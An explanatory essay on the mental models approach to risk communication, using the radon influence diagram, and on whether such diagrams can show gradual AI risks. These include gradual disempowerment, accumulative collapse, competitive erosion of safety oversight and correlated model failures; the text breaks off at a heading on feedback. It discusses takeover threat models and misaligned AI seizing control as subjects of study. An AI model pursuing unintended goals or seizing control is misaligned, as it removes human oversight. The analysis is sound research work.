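# Can expert influence diagrams show gradual and structural AI risks?

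## What is an expert influence diagram, and what is it used for?

An expert influence diagram is a chart that combines what several specialists know about how a hazard arises. Its nodes represent uncertain quantities, decisions or outcomes, and its arrows show which of these affect which. Researchers who study risk communication interview lay people about the hazard, compare their answers with the chart, and write messages to close the gaps that matter. This procedure is called the mental models approach, after the mix of facts, guesses and mistakes (the "mental model") that a person uses to understand how something works.

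A group at Carnegie Mellon University developed the approach around 1990, largely by studying physical hazards such as radon gas in houses. Decision analysts, who help people choose under uncertainty, were already using such diagrams in the early 1980s to summarise what a decision depends on. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, count dozens of applications of the approach since, including vaccines, industrial accidents, storm surges and breast implants.

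The method is a response to criticism of how institutions usually inform the public. According to Granger Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) in *Our Mental Models Approach*, communicators usually ask technical experts what people should be told, then circulate a draft to staff or committees for approval. They don't find out what the audience already believes or which facts its choices depend on. *Our Mental Models Approach* recommends that a message contain what people need to know but don't yet know. Ann Bostrom (1994), in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management*, calls the aim decision support, which means giving readers enough information to choose by their own values. Advocacy, by contrast, starts from a behaviour the communicator wants to encourage.

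### Nodes, arrows and acyclicity

A node can be anything that can vary and that matters to the result, such as the concentration of a gas in a cellar, a person's age, or whether someone buys a test kit. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff explain an arrow by its use in prediction. An arrow from age to severe COVID-19 means that knowing a patient's age should change the forecast of how ill the patient will get. Bostrom more formally describes the diagram as a directed network of probabilistic dependencies between the events in a process. Neither definition requires the first thing to cause the second, though the arrows in a diagram of a physical hazard mostly run from cause to effect. An arrow into a decision instead means that the person deciding knows the quantity at the arrow's start when making the choice.

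Influence diagrams are acyclic, which means that no path of arrows leads from a node back to itself. The reason lies in the arithmetic. Take five uncertain quantities: the radon in the soil under a house (S), the state of the foundation (F), the concentration of radon indoors (R), whether the resident smokes (K) and whether the resident gets lung cancer (L). Draw arrows from S and F to R, and from R and K to L. The probability of any full combination of the five is then

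P(S, F, R, K, L) = P(S) × P(F) × P(R | S, F) × P(K) × P(L | R, K)

where the upright bar reads "given". An analyst needs one table of probabilities for each node, and each table refers only to the nodes that point directly at it. A geologist can fill in one table and a cancer specialist another. Suppose someone now adds an arrow from L back to F, on the ground that people who fall ill repair their foundations. The table for F now needs L, the table for L needs R, and the table for R needs F. There is no place to start, and nothing guarantees that the products add up to one. Expert models for risk communication often stay qualitative, without a full set of numbers, but they take over the notation and the rule comes with it.

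### The radon diagram

Radon made a good test case because experts and the public disagreed sharply about it. Bostrom reports that in a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), experts ranked indoor radon at the top of 31 environmental problems, together with workers' exposure to chemicals. In Roper polls, the public ranked it at or near the bottom of 25.

The physical story runs in one direction. Radon is a radioactive gas that rises out of the ground. *Radon and Lung Cancer*, a medical review, names the soil beneath a building as the most important indoor source and puts the highest concentrations in the basement. Low ventilation lets the gas build up. Half of any amount of radon decays in just under four days. It turns into a chain of radioactive solids, which soon decay in their turn and which people breathe in with the air. Two of these, both forms of polonium, give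 off alpha particles that can damage the cells lining the airways, and lung cancer may follow. In a much simplified form the main path of the diagram is:

radon in soil gas → radon in the basement → radon in the living rooms → dose to the lungs → lung cancer

Other nodes influence the main chain. The state of the foundation affects how much gas gets in, ventilation affects how much stays, the hours a person spends at home affect the dose, and smoking affects the chance that a given dose leads to cancer. *Risk Analysis and Human Behavior* includes the researchers' diagram, which is for a home with a crawl space, and the caption describes it as both a standard and an organising device for lay mental models.

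A homeowner can intervene at several points along this path. A waterproof barrier, or a fan that lowers the air pressure under the floor, keeps radon out of the house, and better ventilation dilutes radon already inside. These choices depend on a test, because nobody can see or smell radon and the EPA advises repairs above a set concentration. Bostrom counts testing, retesting, repairing and testing again as separate decisions, and finds that people make them in stages. In an acyclic diagram, the last test needs its own node because it happens after the repair and its result depends on whether the repair worked.

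### Whose knowledge, and how much of it

No single specialist knows everything in this chart, because the people who understand soil gas are seldom the people who understand lung tissue or install fans. *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, another chapter of the 2001 book, says that no one expert needs to know everything in an expert model, and that drawing the model forces the participants to think systematically about how the parts of their field fit together.

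The opposite difficulty is that experts know too much, so a radiation physicist could keep adding nodes for weeks. The same chapter gives a rule for where to stop, which is that the communicators should settle which decision or decisions the message will inform and let those guide what goes into the diagram. Bostrom gives the example of leaving out the fact that lead is a decay product of radon, because knowing it won't help anyone lower the radon in a house.

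The scope of an expert model therefore depends on whose decision it serves, and the audience helps set it. In the version of the method that Kara Morgan and Fischhoff describe, the team alternates between asking members of the audience about their goals and options and asking scientists what they know that bears on them. For radon, the decision is fairly clearly the homeowner's, because the homeowner owns the foundation. For many other hazards, it is less clear whose decision the model should serve. Bostrom points out that people usually face two kinds of decision about a risk. They decide about their own and their family's exposure, over which they have considerable control, and they also decide as citizens in a democracy, where each of them has little. A diagram for a voter would need different nodes from a diagram for a householder.

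Later researchers have built expert models in less demanding ways. *A qualitative study of the knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors*, on workers who breathe diesel exhaust in British Columbia, took its expert beliefs from a literature review, and cites a study of flood preparedness that interviewed US Army Corps engineers. *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information* used one national health institute's web pages from the first months of 2021 as its expert model, rather than pooling the views of several experts. A comparison with those pages can show whether the institute's messages got through, but not what the institute left out.

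### From diagram to message

*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a scoping review of the method's record, sets out five steps:

1. Draw the expert model from specialists and the literature.
2. Interview members of the audience in an open-ended way, and compare their beliefs with the expert model.
3. Survey a larger sample to find out how common each belief is.
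4. Draft a message that responds to the gaps and mistakes.
5. Test the message on readers and revise it.

Other accounts divide the same work differently. Bostrom's has four steps and begins with the interviews.

*Mental Models Interviews*, also from the 2001 book, recommends that the team substantially complete the expert diagram before designing the interview questions, because the diagram guides the topics. But the interviewer should impose other people's ideas and vocabulary on the respondent as little as possible. Interviews in the radon study opened with "Tell me what you know about radon and any risks it poses." Later prompts covered exposure, health effects, ways of managing the risk, and the respondent's own home.

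These interviews are hard to do well. Granger Morgan (1997), in *Public Perception, Understanding, and Values*, recalls that the team first sent engineering students to record interviews with their friends. Within minutes, most of the friends realised that the student knew a lot about radon and began asking the questions themselves. The team then hired a public health nurse and trained the nurse to repeat what a respondent had just mentioned and ask for more. Such interviews take a great deal of labour, but with a well-defined audience, new ideas became rare after about 20.

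The researchers then code the transcripts by matching each statement to a node or arrow of the expert model, or to a category for statements that do not match. In the radon studies, researchers sorted statements as correct, incorrect, peripheral, background, evaluative or nonspecific. "Radon causes lung cancer" is correct and precise enough to be useful, while "radon causes breast cancer" is incorrect. Peripheral statements are true but help little with the decision, like the one about lead. Background statements are general science, such as that gases spread through a room, and evaluative statements pass judgement, such as that radon is frightening. Nonspecific statements are true but too vague to act on, such as "radon causes cancer", which leaves out the type of cancer. Researchers can also calculate each respondent's coverage, the share of the expert model's nodes that the respondent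 mentions, though this score depends on which nodes the experts drew.

The interviewees' answers were patchy. Bostrom reports that 63% said radon causes cancer, but only 21% named lung cancer, while 29% named breast cancer and 58% said radon affects plants. Half did not mention ways of reducing radon even when the interviewer asked directly, and a fifth mentioned none in either the interview or a later task with photographs.

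The most important mistake was to think that radon, like the waste at a toxic dump, was a lasting contaminant that spoiled a house for good. About a third of Americans believed this, according to Granger Morgan, who thinks it was a reasonable guess. People had heard of long-lived radioactive materials and lingering pesticides, and nobody had told them that radon's decay products vanish quickly. The first EPA brochure urged householders to measure their radon. Someone who believed that nothing could remove it would expect only bad news from a test and a moral dilemma when selling the house, and could quite rationally decide not to test. The diagram helps to locate the error in people's understanding of the exposure process. In over 30% of Bostrom's subjects, beliefs about contamination appeared to go together with not knowing that radon decays, which a message can explain.

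The survey in the third step separates common beliefs from unusual ones. In an interview about power lines, one respondent said that radiation leaks out of nuclear plants, travels along the cables and drips onto people. This alarmed the researchers until later studies showed that hardly anyone else believed it. For the radon survey, the researchers wrote short statements, some correct and some based on misconceptions they had heard, such as that some radon comes from rotting garbage. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from true to false, with "don't know" in the middle.

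Interviews can also correct the expert model. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff instruct teams to add factors that the interviews reveal and the model lacks, and to bring in new specialists if necessary. They cite a study in Kenya of a chemical dip meant to disinfect poultry carcasses. The experts had not realised that consumers were afraid of the chemical and did not want to buy the treated meat. A respondent who mentioned this would have seemed ill-informed when compared with the original expert model, but the model was missing a node.

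Interviews and surveys usually reveal more mistakes than a brochure of reasonable length can correct, so the writers have to set priorities. They then test the draft, most simply by asking people from the audience to read it and say whatever comes to mind. This kind of testing found important problems in every evaluation Granger Morgan's group ran.

### How well the messages work

Two companion papers from 1994 report the best-known trial, which used radon brochures. In *Designing Risk Communications*, Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) wrote two new brochures with the method and compared them with one that the EPA had distributed widely. All three contained roughly the same expert facts, but the new pair did better on other standards of content, structure and organisation. This comparison did not test the brochures on readers.

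In *Evaluating Risk Communications*, Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994) then randomly assigned undergraduates to one of the three brochures or an unrelated task. In the open-ended part of the evaluation, students thought aloud as they read, recalled what they could and worked through practical problems. They also took a true/false test of 58 statements, which covered expert concepts and common misconceptions, and a seven-question multiple-choice test on health effects, detection and repair. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* records a positive result for the new brochures on both outcomes it lists, knowledge and readers' comments.

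Since the brochures contained much the same facts, the new ones probably did better because of how they arranged those facts and addressed known mistakes. The evidence is limited because the participants were undergraduates, who mostly do not own houses, and because one team wrote both the brochures and the exam, which tested for the misconceptions its brochures were meant to correct. The study did not measure whether anyone went on to test a home.

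For other hazards, the evidence for the method is thinner than its reputation suggests. The scoping review, which searched the literature in February 2014, found over 100 papers that applied the method. Ninety stopped before producing a message, and only 12 designed and evaluated one. The review's abstract describes all 12 as tests against a control, but its more detailed count gives eight. The other four compared different formats of their own message, measured readers before and after, or checked scores against a fixed mark. Five of the 12 assigned participants at random.

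All 12 reported a benefit on at least one outcome, and knowledge was the usual one. The five randomised studies are less uniform:

| Hazard | What the researchers compared the message with | Effect on knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Radon | Another brochure; a filler task | Better |
| Mobile phone masts | A neutral text; a newspaper article | Better |
| Animal-to-human transplants | Other formats of the same message | Differed by format |
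| Sexually transmitted disease | A book with the same content; a brochure | No difference |
| Contraception | Another brochure | No difference |

Radon is thus the only one of the five cases in which people learned more from a brochure made with this approach than from a rival brochure. The study of sexually transmitted disease has the most impressive result, which concerns behaviour. Clinical tests showed that young women who had received the control materials were twice as likely to be diagnosed with a disease as those who had seen the new message. However, the new message was an interactive video and the control materials were printed, so the medium may explain part of the difference.

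The reviewers list further reasons for caution. Seven of the 12 studies had at least one of the method's founders as an author, although these did not report better results than the rest. Only four studies tested the message on its intended audience. Unsuccessful trials may have gone unpublished. The reviewers conclude that the approach might be useful and deserves a full systematic review.

There is even less evidence about the diagram itself. Only six of the 12 studies reported building their message by comparing an expert model with lay beliefs, and none compared a message based on a diagram with one based on the same interviews without a diagram. None drew the same hazard in two different ways to see whether the message changed. The interviews were clearly useful, since they revealed the belief in permanent contamination that the EPA had missed, but these trials did not test whether the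 shape of the expert model affects what researchers find.

This may do little harm with radon, because the gas takes one route from the ground to the lungs, specialists broadly agree on that route, and the owner of the house can block it. Risks from AI are much less straightforward. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm. Gradual pathways are slower routes to catastrophe, in which people lose influence bit by bit, smaller harms pile up, competition erodes oversight, or many systems fail together. One question is whether an expert influence diagram can show gradual pathways alongside misalignment and misuse. Another is whether a diagram that handles gradual pathways badly would tilt comparisons with lay beliefs toward stories of sudden takeover, in which misaligned AI seizes control in a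 short time. A third is how researchers could draw and test a fairer diagram.

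## How are gradual and structural AI risks supposed to unfold?

The gradual pathways depend on how people, firms and governments would react to AI, so specialists cannot measure each stage as they can along radon's physical route. Most of the published accounts are arguments or scenarios about things that have not happened yet, but they do name causes and put them in order. Most also include a feedback loop, in which an effect acts back on its own cause.

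### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this loss could become permanent without any sudden jump in what AI can do, and without any AI system plotting against people. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed co-author David Duvenaud for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in August 2025, summarises the claim as a loss of control that happens even if every AI does exactly what it's told.

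According to this argument, institutions serve people now partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. People can therefore put pressure on institutions by withholding their work or money, and a government that ruins its taxpayers soon runs out of revenue. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions can manage without most people, and this pressure weakens even if people keep all their formal rights.

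In the economy, firms replace workers with AI because rivals that have done so can charge less. People lose their wages and then their part in economic decisions, as AI takes over managing and investing too. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read, watch and talk to. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes sceptical of the hypothesis, nevertheless praises the point that until now a culture could last only if it kept its members alive and productive, because otherwise nobody would be left to carry it on. That limit disappears once human labour is unnecessary.

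In this account, the state changes last. A government that draws its income from the output of AI has less reason to care what its citizens want, and officials rely on AI to draft laws and even to find out what the law is. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the result as a bureaucracy that works effectively but has no real democratic participation. Security forces equipped with AI would also make citizens' threat of revolt much weaker.

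Losses in one area spread to the others. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), people who lose economic leverage also lose political influence, while the owners of AI can turn their wealth into political power and use it to decide how society allocates resources and governs technology. *Memetic Capture* (2026) has the loop begin in culture, since people get from culture the values with which they govern everything else:

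AI changes people's values → politics changes → economic regulation changes → firms adopt AI faster → AI changes people's values further

Because the effects form a loop, where they start may not matter much for the outcome, but someone drawing a chart still has to put one node before the others.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. *Memetic Capture* argues that the cultural step has already happened because social media recommendation algorithms have radicalised political debate and shifted elections. It cites only one reference for this, from 2014, which is too little for such a strong causal claim. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, offers something easier to check. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If these teams outperform people without AI but their work reflects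 human values less faithfully, important work would drift away from human values even while a person nominally did each job. Researchers could look for that drift now, well before AI replaces anyone completely.

Governments might fail to correct a slow decline in human participation because it never produces an emergency. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which officials keep focusing on relief for visibly collapsing sectors while this slower decline continues. By about 2049 in this scenario, people still vote, but their representatives merely approve what algorithms recommend. The mechanism is plausible, since governments often neglect slow problems, but the dates and the completeness of the decline are guesses.

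The end state of this process is hard to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows that people might remain numerous and materially prosperous. Permanent disempowerment requires that they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. The analysis scores influence from 0 to 1 and treats its present level separately from the chance of losing it permanently. A country might have a lot of influence today and still be on course to lose it permanently, or have little but be able to recover it. Any such score depends on a judgement about which kinds of influence matter, and whose. Two experts could therefore agree on every fact about a society and still score it differently, which would not happen with a physical measurement such as radon concentration.

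### Accumulative risk

Other researchers expect the damage to build up until society collapses. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe, typically one caused by a misaligned superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse."

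Kasirzadeh compares how harm spreads in decisive and accumulative AI catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe has a single source, a superintelligence with access to factories, power grids and markets, so the harm reaches nearly everything at once. An accumulative one starts in many ordinary AI systems, each of which disturbs only the institutions around it. These disturbances interact, and each one leaves society less able to absorb the next. Kasirzadeh draws this path as a zigzag, in which society may partly recover at times but grows more fragile overall.

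Both hypotheses contain feedback loops. In a sudden takeover, a superintelligence that acquires computing power becomes more capable and can then acquire more. A chart that cannot show loops would therefore leave out part of the sudden takeover story too, although that story still makes sense as a one-way sequence of events.

To illustrate the accumulative hypothesis, Kasirzadeh imagines a "perfect storm" in 2040. Disinformation has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. AI has helped small laboratories to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance, a loop that weakens democratic institutions. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.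 These figures are assumptions of the story and not estimates. The collapse then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents.
2. The blackouts interrupt essential services, and financial markets that AI had already destabilised crash.
3. Protests and riots spread. Years of manipulation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order.
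4. Minor faults in AI systems become serious under the new conditions and disrupt healthcare and communications.
5. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

None of the earlier harms would have ended civilisation by itself, and a healthier society might have survived the attack. But the attack is the most visible step, and on its own it looks like ordinary misuse. A chart of only the last few steps would show a cyberattack and omit the earlier damage that made it fatal.

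The trigger also separates this pathway from gradual disempowerment. An accumulative catastrophe ends in an event, so an expert model could include nodes for the trigger and the collapse, with a probability for each. Gradual disempowerment need not contain any such event. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, the whole process may consist of gradual institutional change, without a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. There might be no identifiable day on which it happened. If a chart required every path to end in a disaster, its makers would have to omit gradual disempowerment or invent a crisis for it.

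Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that collapse is not an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered after earlier civilisations collapsed. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This example supports the claim that a crisis can spread quickly, but not the claim that recovery would be impossible, since most of those economies recovered.

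The other objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with warning signs and thresholds. She also suggests testing the hypothesis in computer simulations of systems with feedback. This is a sensible research programme, but it implies that the thresholds are still unknown. At present, an expert could say which harms make collapse more likely but would have great difficulty saying how much of each is too much.

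### Competitive erosion of oversight

Competition could lower the standard of checking even if nobody wanted it lower. This is a structural risk, which comes more from the incentives and connections around AI than from one faulty system or one bad actor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the structural perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because analysts were dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, the system that malfunctioned or the person who abused it, but the causal chain is often much longer.

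Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is whether the risk would be much lower if one person had behaved differently. It would be if a terrorist uses a drone as a bomb, but in other cases someone else would soon have done much the same thing. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. One of their historical examples is the First World War. The railways ran as intended and nobody misused them, but on one disputed interpretation their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to start a war that many of them saw as defensive.

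AI changes people's incentives, and existing incentives change how people build AI. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the unit. A diagram with a single node for "technical failure" would include the crash but leave out the pressures on the engineers, which are the most useful explanation for it.

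A small table can show the logic of the race. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose between thorough and light safety checks. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for A, then for B.

| | B checks thoroughly | B checks lightly |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks thoroughly** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A checks lightly** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is thorough, A does better by being light (4 instead of 3), because it gets to market first. If B is light, A still does better by being light (2 instead of 1), because otherwise it falls behind and the world is still exposed to B's product. B faces the same choice, so both end up with 2, although each would get 3 if both were thorough. Neither company has been foolish or malicious, and replacing one chief executive with a more careful one would not help much.

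A case from 2026 partly fits this pattern. In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a policy that tied stronger models to stronger safeguards, and it committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. It dropped the pause commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

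The policy now has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. The second column is stricter in several places. For example, once AI can automate top-level research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to withstand the best-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to achieve this alone. It also recommends more checking for the whole industry than it will commit to by itself.

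It is weaker evidence that checking has declined. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, note that the company kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its commitments about future ones. The old pause commitment already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same thresholds without equivalent protections. The explanation also comes from Anthropic itself, which had other reasons to want more freedom, though Williams and Freund believe the collective action problem is real.

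The change to Anthropic's starting point may matter more. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high standard and would lower it only if rivals fell short. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if rivals do better or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, many modelled on Anthropic's. Weaker promises from other companies would complete the loop by giving Anthropic less reason to strengthen its own.

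An appendix to the policy contains a possible way out. Anthropic will at least match its competitors' overall reduction in risk, and delay its own models if necessary, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk. In the table, if A promises to copy whatever B does, B can choose only between both being thorough (3 each) and both being careless (2 each), so it prefers to be thorough. But the promise requires A to see what B is doing, and with more than two companies, a single careless one releases the others from it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still has the appendix.

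### Correlated failures

The last gradual pathway is a growing dependence on the same few AI models, which requires neither a race nor a long decline in human influence. Banks, hospitals and ministries that used to rely on different staff, with different training and blind spots, might all come to rely on these models. A flaw in one model is then a common cause, a single factor that makes several systems fail together, and the chance that they all fail at once can be almost as high as the chance that one does. The dependence may build over years while nothing appears to go wrong, and each institution may even become more reliable than before.

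A common cause differs from a cascade, in which one system's failure makes the next one fail. Kasirzadeh describes both without distinguishing them. Corrupted data could spread through training pipelines that several models share, giving them all the same fault. Or one AI system could make an error that grows as other systems build on its output. The two can combine, because an institution that uses the same model as its supplier will have trouble noticing the supplier's mistake.

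Buying from several companies would help less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement may come from questions that would mislead anybody, and answering exam questions is very different from working in a hospital. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a second model would reliably catch the first one's errors.

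The usual precedent for automated systems failing together is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. According to the US regulators who investigated, a large investor had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which increased the volume and so made the program sell faster. The fall stopped after an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds.

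This was a feedback loop between different programs that were each following their instructions, not a failure of one model that everyone used. So it is better evidence for the danger of fast interactions between automated systems than for the danger of shared models. It also ended well because the exchange could pause trading and because prices can recover. A hospital that has given thousands of patients the wrong treatment cannot undo it with a five-second pause. Kasirzadeh expects more capable trading systems to produce failures that go beyond simple flash crashes, but does not estimate their likelihood or severity.

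### Objections and replies

Most of the published criticism concerns gradual disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* holds that the convincing versions either depend on misalignment or end with power in the hands of a few people, so the idea is a useful way of looking at those two risks but hardly a separate one. It argues that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI does earn wages, governments can tax them. People with money can decide which culture succeeds by choosing what to consume. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The author guesses that a world in which everybody loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power. The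 notes came from a couple of days' reading, and the author calls them very rough.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the critic treats the three areas separately, when the danger is that they weaken each other. Property and taxes depend on a state to enforce them, so rich people are safe only while the state still answers to them. Consumers' choices are a poor defence if AI-made culture has formed their tastes. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. British customs officers, for example, still collect revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Critics have answered that English kings lost their power through rebellion, execution and deposition, which is more like a takeover than a slow decline. That is a fair objection to the example, but it doesn't address the argument about the state.

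Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means, so the two sides could agree about every event in a scenario and still disagree about whether it involves misalignment. Defenders often mean an AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. Such an AI might help a minister win the next election, or help a ministry grow, without protecting anyone's influence thirty years later. If "aligned" instead means an AI that also protects people's long-term interests against their short-term wishes, then gradual disempowerment involves misalignment almost by definition.

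In an expert model, the causes of a risk matter more than its classification. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that market competition could take power from most people while elites let it happen and no one tries to seize control. The result might resemble a coup, but a node for "people seize power using AI" would not describe how it happened.

The same notes give reasons to doubt that competition would overwhelm the people at the top. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. Defenders reply that there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation, and that some leaders might accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a century before their AI takes over. Anyone who refused would have to compete with those who accepted. Anthropic's change of policy suggests that coordination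 is already difficult among a few companies, though they did not have superhuman advisers.

Another objection is that a slow process gives people time to notice and respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that much of the work can wait, because people will understand the problem better once it has begun and will have more capable AI to help them. Jedlička makes a related argument from sociology, that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow things down, such as protest, strikes and regulation. People have resisted disruptive technologies before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Displaced professionals might be better at organising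 than the textile workers were.

This criticism is partly right, since both scenarios describe societies that slide towards disaster with remarkably little opposition. But it is too strong when applied to Kasirzadeh, whose zigzag path includes local recoveries and who also discusses the point at which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. Kasirzadeh's citizens resist surveillance, although the government reacts by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues, as Jedlička acknowledges, expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolution. The historical examples are not very reassuring either, since Jedlička grants that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived.

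Jedlička does not think resistance would lead to a calm outcome either. People whose living depends on the AI industry might form a bloc to defend it, and people who have lost work or autonomy might form another against it. The conflict could begin well before AI can replace everyone, because people act on what they expect. It could also differ between the European Union, China and the United States, which have different laws and institutions. The process might therefore slow down, reverse or turn violent. An expert model that accounted for this would need to include public reaction as a cause, with effects in both directions.

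A last objection is that handing decisions to AI may not be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI might run things better and leave them with more of what they want. People worried about gradual disempowerment can answer that those who have given up control have no remedy if the AI turns out to be less well aligned than they thought. But the disagreement is partly about values. An expert who values human control in itself would treat its loss as an outcome to avoid, while one who cares only about welfare would treat it as a step that may or may not lead to harm, and so would draw at least one more arrow in the diagram.

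## Which features of these risks can the notation show?

Experts who disagree about values could still agree on a chart of causes, as long as the chart can show what they know. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams as a general way to represent decisions, and researchers in risk communication later applied them to hazards like radon. The charts may work well only for such hazards, where one physical event leads to the next. Paz (2025) makes a similar criticism of AI regulation in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, arguing that regulators list harms in advance and match a control to each one, as if causes ran in straight lines, when AI harms often arrive late, grow through feedback, and reappear elsewhere as firms adapt to the rules. Paz offers no data and is criticising legal risk categories, not diagrams, but the criticism would apply to any chart that could show only a single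 sequence of events.

"Linear" here can mean that an effect grows in proportion to its cause or that a chain of causes never loops back on itself. Influence diagrams cannot contain loops, but they can represent effects of any shape, including abrupt ones. Paz's own proposals include structural causal models, which are closely related to influence diagrams.

### Slow harm, behaviour and institutions

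Radon does its damage slowly. *Radon in homes and risk of lung cancer*, which pooled 13 European studies, compared radon levels in the homes where lung cancer patients and other people had lived over the previous 5 to 34 years. After correction for measurement error, the risk rose by about 16% for every extra 100 becquerels per cubic metre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and there seemed to be no threshold below which the gas was harmless. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, describes the extra risk as proportional to both the concentration and the length of exposure, so thirty years at 100 becquerels would add about as much risk as ten years at 300. The radon diagram represents this with a single node, the dose to the lungs, which adds up over years of breathing. A node for the number of jobs that AI has taken over since 2025 would work in the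 same way.

A node in an influence diagram can show the level of a quantity as well as whether an event happens. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2010), in *Modeling challenges with influence diagrams*, describe a medical diagram in which the cost of treatment has five levels, from very low to very high. A node can also hold a percentage. There is still some support for the idea that causal charts are about events. Schaffernicht, in *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, compares several kinds of chart and takes an example from AI research in which lightning or a dropped match starts a forest fire. Each variable is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't, but this is only a convenience that keeps the tables short. System dynamics, a method of simulating how quantities change, would instead follow a quantity continuously through time.

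Researchers also routinely draw nodes for behaviour and institutions, and they don't need a single physical chain to start from. The influence diagram in *S4HARA*, a planning tool for HIV programmes that its developers illustrate with a South African clinic, has nodes for donors, for government, and for culture and religion. Whitaker and Focht put economic, social and political subsystems beside the physical and biological ones in their expert model. For *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance*, the researchers built their diagram partly from the biological mechanism and partly by listing every relevant factor and asking how the factors affect each other.

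Institutions lack an obvious scale. *From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) requires, among other conditions, that every node in a complete decision model have a well-defined set of possible states. "Government" has no such set, so it would have to be replaced with something like "share of clinics that the government requires to offer HIV tests", which leaves out most of what governments do. Drawing the cultural part of gradual disempowerment would take many such substitutions, and each would lose something.

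### Feedback

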